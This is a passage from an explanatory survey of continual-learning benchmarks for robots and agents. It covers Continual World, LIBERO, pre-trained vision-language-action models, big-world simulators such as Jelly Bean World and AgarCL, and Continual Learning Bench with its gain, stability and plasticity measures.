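Aᵢ is the area under the learning curve, which equals the average success rate over the task's training period. Bᵢ is the same quantity for a network that learns only this task, from scratch. If the network trained from scratch averages 60% and the one trained on earlier tasks averages 70%, forward transfer is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the one trained on earlier tasks averages only 40%, forward transfer is −0.5. Unlike Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's measure, this one rises when the network learns the task faster.

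To estimate what was achievable, they also trained networks on pairs of tasks. A learner that always got as much help as its most useful earlier task could give would score 0.46 on CW20. The results below are averages over 20 runs:

| Method | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5 | 73 | 0.20 |
| Equal penalty on all weight changes | 43 | 2 | −0.71 |
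| Elastic weight consolidation | 60 | 2 | −0.17 |
| PackNet | 80 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Replay of all past experience | 12 | 7 | −1.34 |
| Joint training, with rewards rescaled | 65 | – | – |

The two penalties nearly eliminate forgetting, but with them the network learns new tasks more slowly than it would from scratch. PackNet, which gives each task its own weights, does best, but it requires the number of tasks in advance and achieves less than half of the possible transfer.

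Replay does badly on Continual World, unlike on split image tests. It forgets little, mainly because it learns little in the first place. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that the critic, a second network that estimates how good each action is, causes this poor performance. The penalty methods and PackNet let the critic adapt freely to the current task, but replay also requires it to fit all the old ones. Joint training, which is usually the upper limit on image tests, also scores below PackNet here.

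Forward transfer fell for every method when the ten tasks were repeated, although earlier training on them should have helped the arm. It dropped from 0.32 to 0.08 for ordinary training and from 0.21 to 0.17 for PackNet. In the video tests, by contrast, networks generally benefited when objects returned. The set-up partly explains the drop. Each repeated task gets a new set of outputs, and the program empties the store of recent experience at every switch, so the arm starts again with random movements. Transfer from a task to itself improved when the researchers kept the old experience or let the arm explore using what it had already learned. The network may also have lost plasticity.

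In *COOM*, Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023) found a similar conflict in tasks based on the video game Doom, where the learner sees images. Of the methods they ran on every sequence, ordinary training had the best average forward transfer but led to far more forgetting than PackNet.

### LIBERO: 130 tasks learned from demonstrations

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, wanted to know what kind of knowledge a robot loses. If it can no longer fetch juice from the fridge, it may have forgotten where the fridge is or how to open it. Their benchmark has 130 simulated tasks, generated from descriptions of everyday human activities and divided into suites that vary one thing at a time:

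| Suite | Tasks | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 10 | Where the right bowl is | The objects, and the goal of putting the bowl on a plate |
| LIBERO-Object | 10 | Which object to pick up | The pick-and-place movement |
| LIBERO-Goal | 10 | What the robot has to do | The objects and their positions |
| LIBERO-100 | 100 | All of these | – |

The last suite consists of 90 short tasks, meant for pre-training, and ten long ones, known as LIBERO-Long or LIBERO-10. The robot receives camera images and a written instruction. For each task, it learns to imitate 50 demonstrations that people recorded by controlling the arm remotely.

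The table gives results for one of the three network designs that Liu and colleagues tried. The first figure for each suite is the average success rate, in percent, while learning a task. Forgetting is the average drop, in percentage points, from the success rate reached on a task to the rate when that task is checked later.

| Method | Spatial, while learning | Spatial, forgetting | Long, while learning | Long, forgetting |
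|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72 | 81 | 54 | 63 |
| Replay | 65 | 27 | 48 | 32 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 23 | 33 | 13 | 22 |
| PackNet | 55 | 7 | 22 | 8 |

Ordinary training learned new tasks best on all four sets of ten tasks. Liu and colleagues describe this as better forward transfer than any continual learning method achieved, and conclude that those methods interfere with learning new tasks. Unlike the measure in *Continual World*, however, theirs doesn't subtract the score of a network that learns each task alone. The results therefore show that the continual learning methods slowed learning, but not that earlier tasks helped.

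Two other findings look different in light of later work. Replacing the instruction with a label such as "Task 5" made no significant difference, so these networks apparently used it only to identify the task. And pre-training on the 90 short tasks sometimes made later learning worse.

### Pre-trained robot models

By 2026, researchers were running LIBERO with vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Researchers build these models from a network trained on images and text from the internet, and usually train them further on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

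In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Huihan Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, Pi0 and GR00T N1.5, storing about 20% of each task's data for replay. Average forgetting across four suites was 3 points for GR00T and −2 for Pi0, meaning that Pi0 improved slightly on old tasks. For three small networks trained from scratch with the same share of stored data, forgetting was between 13 and 25 points. When only 2% of the data was stored, forgetting was roughly 10 to 20 points for the large models and 40 to 50 for the small ones.

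Without replay, the large models lost 56 to 76 points on the two suites tested, and elastic weight consolidation hardly helped. The resistance to forgetting in the paper's title therefore depends on replay. Still, much of the lost skill was easy to recover. When the researchers retrained Pi0 on a task after training it on the next one, it regained its best score in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, while a small network needed 33% to 187%. The retraining used the task's full set of demonstrations, so it saved computation but not data.

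Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, got rid of replay too. Their model learned five tasks in turn by reinforcement learning, with no protection for old ones. They updated it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each table of original weights W₀ and trains only a correction to it, the product of two much thinner tables: W = W₀ + BA. Forgetting was 0.3 points on LIBERO-Spatial, 1.0 on LIBERO-Object and −2.4 on the long tasks. Final success was within 5 points of joint training on all three. Changing any one part of the recipe ruined it, as these LIBERO-Spatial results show:

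| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Success on five tasks never trained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 81.2 | 0.3 | 57.1 |
| Imitating demonstrations instead of reinforcement learning | 29.9 | 78.7 | 1.1 |
| Updating all weights directly, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | 0.0 |
| Small network instead of the large model | 13.1 | 11.4 | 0.0 |

Hu and colleagues attribute the first change to the source of the training examples. In reinforcement learning, the model tries its own actions and strengthens the ones that work. It almost never tries actions it was already very unlikely to choose, so its behaviour changes gradually. Imitation trains the model to copy the demonstrator's action, however unlikely the model was to choose it before, which can require much larger changes.

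Their explanation of why LoRA limits forgetting is less complete. A much wider version of LoRA forgot only 0.6 points, even though its changes were on average almost as complex as those of full training, so the small size of LoRA's correction does not seem to fully explain the result. Full training changed some layers far more than others, and Hu and colleagues suspect that the forgetting occurred in those layers.

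### Better learning or easier tests?

On the same tasks and with the same memory, the large models forget less and succeed more often than small networks. But several features of the tests make the results look better than they would in a working robot.

One reason for the low forgetting may be how much the model could already do at the start. Hu and colleagues chose tasks on which it sometimes succeeded, so that reinforcement learning had something to build on. Before training on the stream, it succeeded in 57% of attempts on the LIBERO-Spatial training tasks and 83% on the long tasks. Training improved existing skills more than it added new ones, and it raised success on the long tasks by only 7 percentage points. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the version trained to imitate demonstrations started from the same 57% and forgot nearly everything.

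Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, give three further reasons for doubt. LIBERO's tasks resemble each other, with the same arm and similar scenes. The models may have been trained on LIBERO during pre-training, in which case the stream only restores what they had already learned. And experimenters often rescale the robot's movements using statistics from the whole stream, which gives the model information about tasks it hasn't trained on yet.

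Huihan Liu and colleagues partly answer the second objection. They also tested a version of Pi0 pre-trained on images and text but not on robot data. With the larger memory, it forgot only 2 points on average over three suites and succeeded slightly more often than the full model. Pi0 with no pre-training didn't forget either, but it succeeded only 66% of the time, against 86% for the full model. With that much replay, pre-training mainly improved learning. Its effect on forgetting was clearer when the memory was small.

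The most serious problem is that LIBERO tests old tasks in scenes like those the robot trained on. In *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026), Ruiz, Tuytelaars and colleagues repeated the replay experiment with Pi0 and then retested every task on LIBERO-Plus, which keeps the tasks but changes the background, lighting, camera position, object layout, robot's starting position or wording of the instruction, or adds sensor noise.

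| Suite | Forgetting, original scenes (points) | Forgetting, altered scenes (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 2.6 | 40 |
| Object | −0.5 | 48 |
| Goal | −1.7 | 42 |
| LIBERO-10 | −3.6 | 16 |

Success rates in the altered scenes were lower from the start, which probably explains the smaller drop on LIBERO-10, where they had less room to fall. After one or two more tasks, success in the altered scenes often fell to about zero. The stored examples all came from the original scenes, so replay preserved the skill only there. This would be a serious failure in a household robot, because people move objects around their homes.

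Ruiz and colleagues trained simple readouts to find an object's position from the network's internal activity. Readouts trained on the original scenes did very badly on the altered ones, while those trained on the altered scenes did much better. The network's activity apparently still contained some information about where things were, but in a form that a readout fitted to the original scenes couldn't use.

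These tests cover Pi0 with replay. Hu and colleagues' recipe might hold up better, since it raised success on held-out tasks in LIBERO-Spatial from 52% to 57%. When they gave each task its own camera position or lighting, forgetting stayed below 1 point. But they tested each task under its training conditions, so it would be useful to run their finished models on LIBERO-Plus. They also warn that some high LIBERO scores come from training that broke the rules of continual learning, for example by including the test tasks.

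### Tests on physical arms

Zhu and colleagues ran their own stream on two real robot arms with four cameras. There are five tasks for one arm and five for both, including stacking, hanging, pressing and folding clothes. People recorded 4,000 demonstrations by guiding the arms. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 100, with partial credit for completed steps, and used π0.5, a successor to Pi0:

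| Training | One arm, final score | One arm, backward transfer | Two arms, final score | Two arms, backward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each task | 86.9 | – | 88.0 | – |
| Joint training | 82.6 | – | 83.2 | – |
| One task after another | 31.4 | −81.0 | 38.3 | −68.6 |
| One task after another, with replay | 97.2 | 1.5 | 97.2 | 1.9 |

Replay prevented forgetting and outperformed separate models, so earlier tasks seem to have helped with later ones. Zhu and colleagues also report stable learning on a stream of all ten tasks that switched between one arm and two arms.

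They argue that joint training did worse because the tasks interfere when a model learns them all at once. The two-arm results fit this, since replay beat joint training on every task. With one arm, nearly all the gap comes from one task, where joint training scored 33 and replay scored 100. On the other four, joint training averaged 95 and replay 96.5. Joint training had the same computing budget as the sequential methods, and more training might have closed the gap.

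Storing 2% of the demonstrations was enough to keep backward transfer at about 0, while storing 0.2% gave −9. Backward transfer depended more on how often the model saw the stored examples, and was −21 when they made up only 5% of training.

Zhu and colleagues say that real data causes more forgetting than earlier simulated tests found, but the difference is not large. Without replay, Huihan Liu and colleagues' models lost 56 to 76 points in simulation, compared with 69 to 81 on the real arms, though the two studies scored success and forgetting differently. The simulation was a fairly good guide to forgetting, because models that learn by imitation forget most of their old tasks without replay and very little with it on both real and simulated arms.

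There is no comparable evidence here for reinforcement learning on real arms. Hu and colleagues' model made 10,240 attempts at each LIBERO-Spatial task. At a minute per attempt, a real arm would need about a week of continuous work for each task. A person or an automated system would also have to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and then reset the objects.

### How realistic the tests are

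Robot tests are fully interactive only when the robot learns by reinforcement learning. In *Continual World* and in Hu and colleagues' experiments, the robot's own movements produce its training data. In the standard version of LIBERO and on Zhu and colleagues' robot arms, the robot learns from demonstrations that people recorded beforehand, so its actions affect what it sees during a test but not what it learns.

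The task streams are built much like Split CIFAR-100. Each task has a clear start and end, and the robot gets either a separate set of outputs for the task or an instruction that identifies it. An instruction is more realistic than a task number, because people tell robots what to do. But the robot never trains on most tasks again, and it stops learning during tests. Wołczyk and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to adapt as its hardware wears out, but the arm in their benchmark does not wear over 20 million steps.

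Simulating Mitchell and colleagues' box would be a good way to fill this gap. The robot would push one box after another while the typical centre of mass drifted slowly and without warning, and older kinds of box would return occasionally. The score could be the number of pushes needed to get each box to the target. A robot that learned well would need fewer pushes over time, including for boxes unlike any it had met before.

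## Simulated worlds too large for the learner

The robot arm in *Continual World* has ten tasks, so a large enough network could in principle learn them all and then stop. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton think many real problems are too large for this. According to the Alberta research institute Amii (2023), their big world hypothesis is that the world is often several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, which therefore can't represent the best way to behave. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, explain that a learner limited in this way does best if it keeps adapting to make good use of its capacity. It also has to choose what to forget.

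Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with ten floors and ten locked rooms on each. Every room has its own door code, which never changes. The robot can store only ten codes. It spends one day on each floor in turn and visits every room there ten times. If it doesn't have a room's code, the delivery fails and someone tells it the code.

- A robot that learns the first floor's codes and then stops learning opens every door on one day in ten and no doors on the other days. Its success rate is 10%.
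- A robot that replaces its codes each day fails only on its first visit to each room. Its success rate is 90%.

The robot that keeps learning is much better to have, even though it forgets everything from the day before and would do very badly on a final test of all 100 doors. Nothing in the building changes, and the robot has to keep learning only because its memory is too small. If it also had to visit a post room every day and had space for an eleventh code, it should store the post room's code rather than one left over from yesterday.

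### A test that larger learners can't exhaust

Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, propose two requirements for a simulated world. The best learner of any finite size should never be able to stop learning, and extra capacity should never stop paying off. Let c be the amount of information about the past that a learner can hold, and let L(c) be the lowest long-run error that any learner of that capacity can reach. The second requirement is that L(c) falls in proportion to

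1/cᵏ, for some positive number k.

If k is 1, doubling the capacity halves the error, however large the learner already is. In many classical problems the error falls exponentially, for example as 1/2ᶜ, which is so fast that there is soon almost nothing left to gain. Going from a capacity of 10 to 20 lowers the error from 0.1 to 0.05 in the first case, and from about 0.001 to 0.000001 in the second.

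The delivery robot's building doesn't meet this requirement. With space for 20 codes, the robot can keep one floor's codes permanently and reduce its failures from 10% to 9%. With space for 100 codes, it never fails after the first round, so more memory wouldn't help. Kumar and colleagues make the same objection to tests built from MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet.

They also define forgetting as losing information that would have helped the learner predict what comes next, and implasticity as failing to take in useful information from the latest observation. They prove that a learner's long-run error is the sum of forgetting and implasticity. By this definition the robot does forget, because it will need the first floor's codes again. But if the building changed a floor's codes before each return, losing the old ones wouldn't hurt the robot's predictions, even though its backward transfer would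 be just as poor.

Kumar and colleagues' example of a big world is Rule 110, a row of cells that each hold a 0 or a 1. At every step, a cell's new value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. If the row is endless, this rule can carry out any computation a computer can. The researchers showed a network 16 cells, hid another 16 that influenced them, and had it predict the visible cells up to 16 steps ahead. For the longer predictions, doubling the network's size roughly halved its error. But this version has only 32 cells, so a large enough learner with a memory could work out what the hidden ones were doing and would then have nothing more to learn.

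Extra capacity also doesn't help if the training method can't use it. In a later test by Lewandowski and colleagues, deep linear networks improved as they grew, while deep nonlinear networks, which nearly everyone uses, struggled.

### Jelly Bean World

*Jelly Bean World* (Platanios, Saparov and Mitchell, 2020) puts an agent on an endless grid that contains jelly beans, bananas, onions, walls, trees and truffles. The program creates the grid in blocks of 64 by 64 cells as the agent approaches. The items follow patterns that an agent could learn, such as that jelly beans tend to lie near bananas and the rare truffles appear in forests. Each agent runs without restarts.

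The agent can see and smell. It sees the colours of items up to eight cells away, but smells only the cell it is standing on. Scent spreads from cell to cell according to this rule:

new scent = scent of items in the cell + 0.4 × old scent + 0.14 × total old scent of the four neighbouring cells.

Sight is therefore precise but short-range, while smell reaches further but mixes all the items together. In the experiments, the agent could step forward, turn left or turn right. The experimenter decides what earns a reward and can change it at any time. In the main experiment, the agent gained 1 point for each jelly bean and lost 1 point for each onion.

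Platanios and colleagues trained agents with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the agent's behaviour. The agents improved for about a million steps, then declined, and eventually collected nothing. Some stayed in an area they had already emptied of jelly beans, while others turned on the spot. Agents trained with DQN, a method that estimates the value of each possible action, also got stuck.

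These agents failed by cutting off their own supply of new experience, which can't happen with a fixed set of photographs. The experiment doesn't show whether their networks had also lost plasticity. Putting an agent with an untrained network in the same emptied area could test this. If it soon walked away and found jelly beans, the old network must have been part of the problem.

In another experiment, the goal alternated every 100,000 steps between collecting jelly beans while avoiding onions and doing the opposite. The agents had to learn each goal from scratch every time it returned, and eventually they could achieve neither. In the object videos, networks usually benefited from seeing objects again. The difference may be that an object keeps the same label when it reappears, while the two goals require opposite responses to the same onion, and agents can tell which goal applies only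 from the rewards.

Agents that first learned to collect jelly beans, and only later had to avoid onions as well, learned the combined task faster than agents that faced it from the start, but all performed about equally by the end. When the goal was to collect onions, agents with sight and smell did worse than agents with sight alone, even though smell provided extra information.

### AgarCL: conditions that change as the agent grows

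*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) describes AgarCL, which is based on the online game Agar.io. While experimenters change the goals in Jelly Bean World on a schedule, conditions in AgarCL change mainly because of what the agent does. The agent is a round cell in a square arena with 500 food pellets, ten viruses and eight rivals that follow fixed rules. It grows by eating pellets and smaller cells, and dies if a larger cell eats it. It then restarts with a mass of 25, but the arena doesn't reset, and the cell that ate it keeps the extra mass.

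The agent receives a 128-by-128-pixel image of the arena around it, with separate layers for pellets, viruses, rivals and itself. At each step it chooses a direction, and it can also eject some of its mass or split in two to catch faster prey. Its reward is the change in its mass.

A cell's speed is 100 / mass^0.439, and it loses 0.2% of its mass every second. At a mass of 25, its speed is about 24, and it can keep its size by eating one pellet, which adds 1 to its mass, every 20 seconds. At a mass of 1,000, its speed is about 5, and it needs two pellets a second. The view also zooms out as the cell grows, so objects look smaller. An agent that has learned to play as a large cell still needs the skills it learned as a small one, because it becomes small again after being eaten.

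Mohamed and colleagues trained agents with DQN, PPO and SAC, a method that also rewards varied behaviour. Training on the full game lasted 160 million frames, and they averaged the results over ten runs. They also made simpler games without rivals or viruses. The scores below appear to be the net mass gained:

| Game | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets along a square path, with restarts | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 |
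| Pellets along a square path, no restarts | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 |
| 500 scattered pellets, no restarts | 132 | 4,018 | 0 | 7,215 |
| 250 scattered pellets, no restarts | – | 144 | – | – |
| Full game | 4 | 8 | 22 | – |

In the full game, no method doubled its starting mass on average. Much of the difficulty seems to be finding food. Without restarts, an agent that strayed from the square path rarely found its way back. Halving the number of scattered pellets reduced PPO's score by 96%.

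The agents also failed to discover tactics that need several steps. In one game, an agent with a mass of 3,000 faced a motionless rival of 5,000 across a line of viruses. It could have won by firing some of its mass at the viruses, which would have broken the rival into pieces small enough to eat. The agents trained with each of the three methods learned to stay still instead.

The full-game scores may make these methods look worse than they are. A game with no set end has no natural period over which to tune an agent, so Mohamed and colleagues reused the settings that worked best in a simpler game, where there were no rivals and cells didn't lose mass. They also found that PPO often collapsed in one small game with settings from another.

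To test whether continued learning helps, Mohamed and colleagues made the game easier, with 1,024 pellets and faster regrowth, and froze copies of a PPO agent after 32 and 48 million steps. The frozen copies did well at first but later collapsed. This fits the big world hypothesis, but it is weak evidence that no fixed agent could succeed. The game's rules and the rivals' strategies never change, so the copies may have stopped learning too early. Mohamed and colleagues also didn't test Kumar and colleagues' requirement that larger networks keep doing better.

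The results with four rivals instead of eight are unclear. The main text reports that a frozen agent remained stable, but an appendix reports that agents frozen after 32 million steps collapsed with four rivals too.

### Loss of plasticity in photographs and a walking robot

In the easier version of AgarCL, the PPO agent that kept learning also began to get worse before 100 million frames. Loss of plasticity is a possible cause. Dohare and colleagues found similar declines in their long series of photograph pairs and in two other experiments.

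One was their version of CIFAR-100, in which all the earlier images stay available. They compared a network that kept training with one that was retrained from scratch each time new classes were added. The network that kept training was better at first, but it fell behind after about 40 classes. With all 100 classes, it was about 5% less accurate.

The other experiment used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, which learned to walk with PPO. Dohare and colleagues changed the friction between its feet and the ground every 2 million steps. The robot learned to walk at first, but adapted less and less well as the friction kept changing. Performance also declined when the friction stayed constant. It rose for about 3 million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot was failing in every attempt. Re-randomising little-used units helped the robot, as it had with photographs,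 especially when combined with a penalty that kept the weights small.

These results are good evidence that researchers can learn something about agents from split image tests. The same weakness appeared in image classifiers and in a walking robot, and the same kind of remedy helped both. But Dohare and colleagues had to change the usual image test to see the weakness. They used very long streams or kept all the old images, and they measured how well the network learned new material. An ordinary Split CIFAR-100 score would have mixed any loss of plasticity with a much larger amount of forgetting.

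AgarCL shows how far the lesson carries over. Mohamed and colleagues added three remedies for loss of plasticity to PPO, with these average final scores:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PPO alone | 763 |
| Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks all the weights and adds random values | 2,074 |
| Continual backpropagation, Dohare and colleagues' remedy | 3,676 |
| ReDo, which resets inactive units | 4,234 |

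Their table labels these as full-game scores, but they almost certainly come from the easier version, because PPO's score is nearly a hundred times as high as in their other full-game results. The ten runs of each method varied so much that each improvement over PPO is only about twice its standard error. With the usual 500 pellets and slower regrowth, agents trained with the remedies showed little sign of learning. Mohamed and colleagues conclude that the main obstacles are probably exploration and working out which earlier actions led to a reward, neither of which arises in image classification.

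### Should deployed agents keep learning?

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi argue in *Position* (2026) that many reinforcement learning agents should keep learning after deployment. Their argument applies when an agent is too limited to find the best possible behaviour and still receives a reliable reward. It doesn't apply to a program that has solved checkers, for example, because further learning couldn't improve its play.

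The paper gives four reasons why an agent that stops learning after training will fall behind. Its own actions change its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes what its users like. The surroundings also change by themselves, people change their goals, and situations arise that the training never covered.

One of their examples is a system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city, which affects the matches available later. The system updates its estimates from the results as they come in. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year.

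The Rusting Pendulum is a small test in which a motor has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while rust gradually stiffens the joint. One agent learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. For comparison, copies of it saved every 30,000 steps ran without further learning. On a pendulum that didn't rust, these frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner. On the rusting one they fell behind because they hadn't learned to push hard enough.

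A company could instead retrain its agent often. Behdin and colleagues accept that retraining is a form of learning, and that it can count as continual if the agent itself decides when to do it. They object to people making that decision, because performance suffers until somebody acts. This makes the disagreement much smaller than the paper's main claim suggests. Their other main commercial example, Cursor Tab, releases a new version every couple of hours, which could equally be called frequent retraining. They don't report how Lyft's system would have compared with one retrained every night. In the pendulum test, saving a copy every 1,000 steps would presumably have closed most of the gap.

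Another reply is that a large fixed model might already be able to cope. A model trained on pendulums with many amounts of rust could detect that the rod was responding slowly and push harder, without changing its weights. Behdin and colleagues answer that training can't cover everything an agent will meet over a long deployment. They accept that learning from the input alone could count as continual learning, but consider it an open question whether a limited input can hold enough experience. The pendulum experiment didn't include such an agent, so it can't settle the question.

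Another reason to prefer a fixed agent is safety, since engineers can test it thoroughly before release. Behdin and colleagues reply that an agent can become unsafe by staying the same while its surroundings change, and they recommend constant monitoring with a fallback version ready. Frequent retraining has an advantage here because engineers can test each new version before it reaches users.

Dohare and colleagues' walking robot is the strongest evidence against just letting an agent keep learning. With constant friction, a copy frozen after 3 million steps would have walked far better than the agent that kept learning. But the performance of the frozen copies in AgarCL also collapsed, so neither freezing an agent nor letting it keep learning is safe by default. The case for continual learning in deployment depends on methods that can run for a very long time without degrading, and an endless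 simulated world is an inexpensive place to look for them.

### Realistic structure, artificial content

In Jelly Bean World and AgarCL, unlike in most of the robot streams, the agent's actions determine what it learns from next, old situations return on no fixed schedule, and learning never stops for a test. AgarCL also has no task boundaries, which rules out elastic weight consolidation and distillation in their usual forms.

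The feedback is less realistic. An AgarCL agent learns the exact change in its mass at every step, whereas Cursor learns little from a rejected suggestion. Mohamed and colleagues also deliberately kept the content very simple and started the agents from random weights. They point out that the dungeon game NetHack depends heavily on language and prior knowledge, and that successful Minecraft agents often rely on human demonstrations. If an agent failed in one of these games, it would be hard to tell whether it had failed at continual learning or at something else.

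This makes failures easier to explain, but it leaves out the knowledge that most deployed agents now start with. A language model could probably infer, without further training, that it should leave an area with no jelly beans.

The big world hypothesis implies that simulations have limits. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton and Javed, who have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator. Artificial worlds are therefore best for finding faults in a learning method. If an agent stops collecting jelly beans after a million steps, its developers should fix the problem before using it for a real task, but success in the same world would be much weaker evidence that it could do that task.

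## Continual Learning Bench: agents that work in one place over time

Unlike the agents in Jelly Bean World and AgarCL, an agent built on a large language model already knows how to program and query a database. It lacks knowledge of the particular place where it works, such as which file holds the main code or what a company's column names mean. A new employee learns this within weeks, but in Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #3* (2026), Parth Asawa, a doctoral student at Berkeley, complains that coding agents mostly don't. An agent may start a new session by running dozens of commands to see how the code is laid out, even if it explored the same code the day before.

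Most agent benchmarks couldn't detect an improvement here because they restart the agent before every problem, so it knows no more at the last problem than it did at the first. Running the same problems in a row without restarts isn't enough either, because solving one may not help with the next. Asawa's example is AIME, a mathematics competition, where solving the first problem is little help with the second. If an agent's scores stayed flat over such a series, nobody could tell whether it had failed to learn or had nothing to learn. Anyone who builds streams from existing agent tests faces the same difficulty. Tests of recall over long conversations check whether an agent can find an old fact, but not whether the fact improves its work.

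Asawa and colleagues designed *Continual Learning Bench*, released in June 2026, so that earlier problems should help with later ones. Using the full name avoids confusion with benchmarks that have similar short names, such as *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), in which agents practise on two basic tasks before attempting a harder one.

Asawa and colleagues use "task" for a whole series of related problems, which is much larger than a task in a split image test. "Series" is a clearer word for it. There are six, with 301 problems in all:

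| Series | Problems | What the agent can discover | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels exist, including those silent at the moment | Mapping all the occupied frequencies |
| Bug fixing | 19 bugs in two open-source projects | Where things are in the code and how to run the tests | Correct fixes in few steps |
| Survival estimates | 20 datasets from five studies of a fictional disease | Which traits predict survival in every study | Accurate estimates for 36 groups of patients |
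| Database questions | 40 questions | What the tables and columns mean | Correct answers after few queries |
| Poker | 120 hands | Each opponent's fixed strategy | Profit |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | Growth rates shared by groups of products and stores | Accurate five-year forecasts |

Every series of problems must meet three criteria. First, the agent must have plenty of room to improve at the start, and a stronger model must not be able to make up the difference with general knowledge alone. Second, the problems must share a hidden structure that makes later ones easier once the agent has found it. Third, earlier problems must provide evidence about that structure, such as error messages or failed tests.

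The survival series only loosely meets the last criterion. The agent never learns its score, so it can improve only by noticing where the studies agree or conflict. The systems learned very little on this series.

After two members of the team had checked a series, two or three specialists in its field reviewed it, each spending about two hours per round. They judged whether the work was realistic, whether early discoveries would be useful later, and whether performance should measurably improve. Their approval is reasonable evidence that a person could learn from the series, but it doesn't show how much. Snorkel AI, the data company that helped develop the benchmark, is working on human baselines for some of the series, according to the *Continual Learning Bench* website.

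### Forty questions about one database

The database series imitates the first weeks of a data engineer's job. The agent has to answer 40 questions about Amazon products and reviews in ten tables, which cover office products, electronics and musical instruments. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question before giving an answer. A correct answer scores

1 − (exploratory queries used / 15),

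and a wrong or missing answer scores 0.

Asawa and colleagues took real data and gave it problems that are common in company databases. Column names are cryptic abbreviations, such as "prc" for price. Electronics prices are in cents, while other prices are in dollars. Some tables exist for only two of the three product groups. One column looks useful but holds an out-of-date average rating, and only for 30% of office products.

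One question is how many verified purchases there are in electronics. An agent that knows the electronics reviews are in a table called "g2_reviews", and that the column "vrf" marks verified purchases, can answer with one query and score 0.93. An agent new to the database might need three queries and score 0.80. Misunderstanding the data lowers the score far more than a few extra queries do. An agent that mistakes cents for dollars gets a price wrong by a factor of 100 and scores 0.

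After question 20, a migration makes some of this knowledge stale:

- Electronics gets a new price column with updated prices, but the old column stays.
- Office product reviews get a new column for verified purchases, with only 70% of the rows filled in.
- The review date for musical instruments moves into separate columns for year and month, and 30% of the old dates disappear.
- A new table of product attributes for musical instruments replaces the old one, which loses some of its rows and gets "_legacy" added to its name.

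The old price column is especially likely to mislead the agent, because a query that worked before the migration still runs without an error but returns old prices. The agent can't just discard everything it learned, since much of the database hasn't changed. Asawa says in a talk about *Continual Learning Bench* that the agent is told about the migration and finds out when its answers are wrong.

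### Gain: the same system with and without its experience

Because the problems vary in difficulty, a rising score is not good evidence of learning. A high total is not good evidence either, since a system that scores 0.7 on every problem has learned nothing but has a higher total than one that improves from 0.3 to 0.6.

Gain avoids these faults by comparing each system with itself. The system keeps its experience throughout the stateful run, while the experimenters wipe its memory before every problem in the stateless run. For problem t,

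gain(t) = stateful score(t) − stateless score(t).

Gain on the tenth problem is how much the first nine helped. The subtraction removes the effects of the problem's difficulty and the model's general ability, because both affect the two runs equally. Gain can be negative, because an agent that relies on its old notes after the migration may do worse than one that has never seen the database.

The six series have very different scales, from fractions of a point to profits at poker. To average over them, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

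normalised gain = (mean stateful score − mean stateless score) / (maximum score − mean stateless score).

If a system averages 0.6 with its experience and 0.4 without it, and the maximum is 1.0, its normalised gain is 0.2 / 0.6, or one third. This division makes the same improvement count for more when a system starts out strong. Going from 0.8 to 0.9 gives a normalised gain of one half, although the improvement is only half as large as in the first example. *Continual World* scaled forward transfer in much the same way.

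A system can also show a large gain because its stateless score is low. On the survival series, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad had the lowest score of the twelve systems tested but the largest gain, because it did even worse without its notes. For this reason Asawa and colleagues also report a normalised reward, which compares each system with GPT-5.4's stateless score instead of the system's own. A negative normalised reward means that a system with experience did worse than GPT-5.4 did starting afresh each time.

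### Stability and plasticity

Most of the series have stages, such as the two halves of the database series or a run of hands against one poker opponent. On the first problem of a stage, the agent can use only knowledge from earlier stages. On later problems, it also has experience of the new conditions. Asawa and colleagues use this difference to split normalised gain into two parts. The stability part is the gain on first problems, multiplied by their share of the series and divided by the same room for improvement as in normalised gain. The plasticity part is calculated the same way for all the other problems, and the two parts add up to the normalised gain.

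A series might have ten problems in two stages of five, with a stateless score of 0.4 on every problem. With its experience, the system scores 0.4 on problem 1, 0.6 on problem 6, and 0.625 on each of the others, so its average is again 0.6.

- Stability: 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.4) / 0.6 ≈ 0.03.
- Plasticity: 0.8 × (0.625 − 0.4) / 0.6 = 0.30.

The total is again one third, and nearly all of it comes from learning within stages. Sonnet with a notepad had the largest stability part. Full context and Claude Code adapted best within stages, but GPT-5.4 with full context had almost no stability part.

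"Stability" here means doing well at the start of something new, whereas the term usually means keeping old abilities. The measure also uses very few problems. The database series has only two first problems, questions 1 and 21, and the agent has no experience to reuse on question 1, so the series' stability score depends entirely on question 21.

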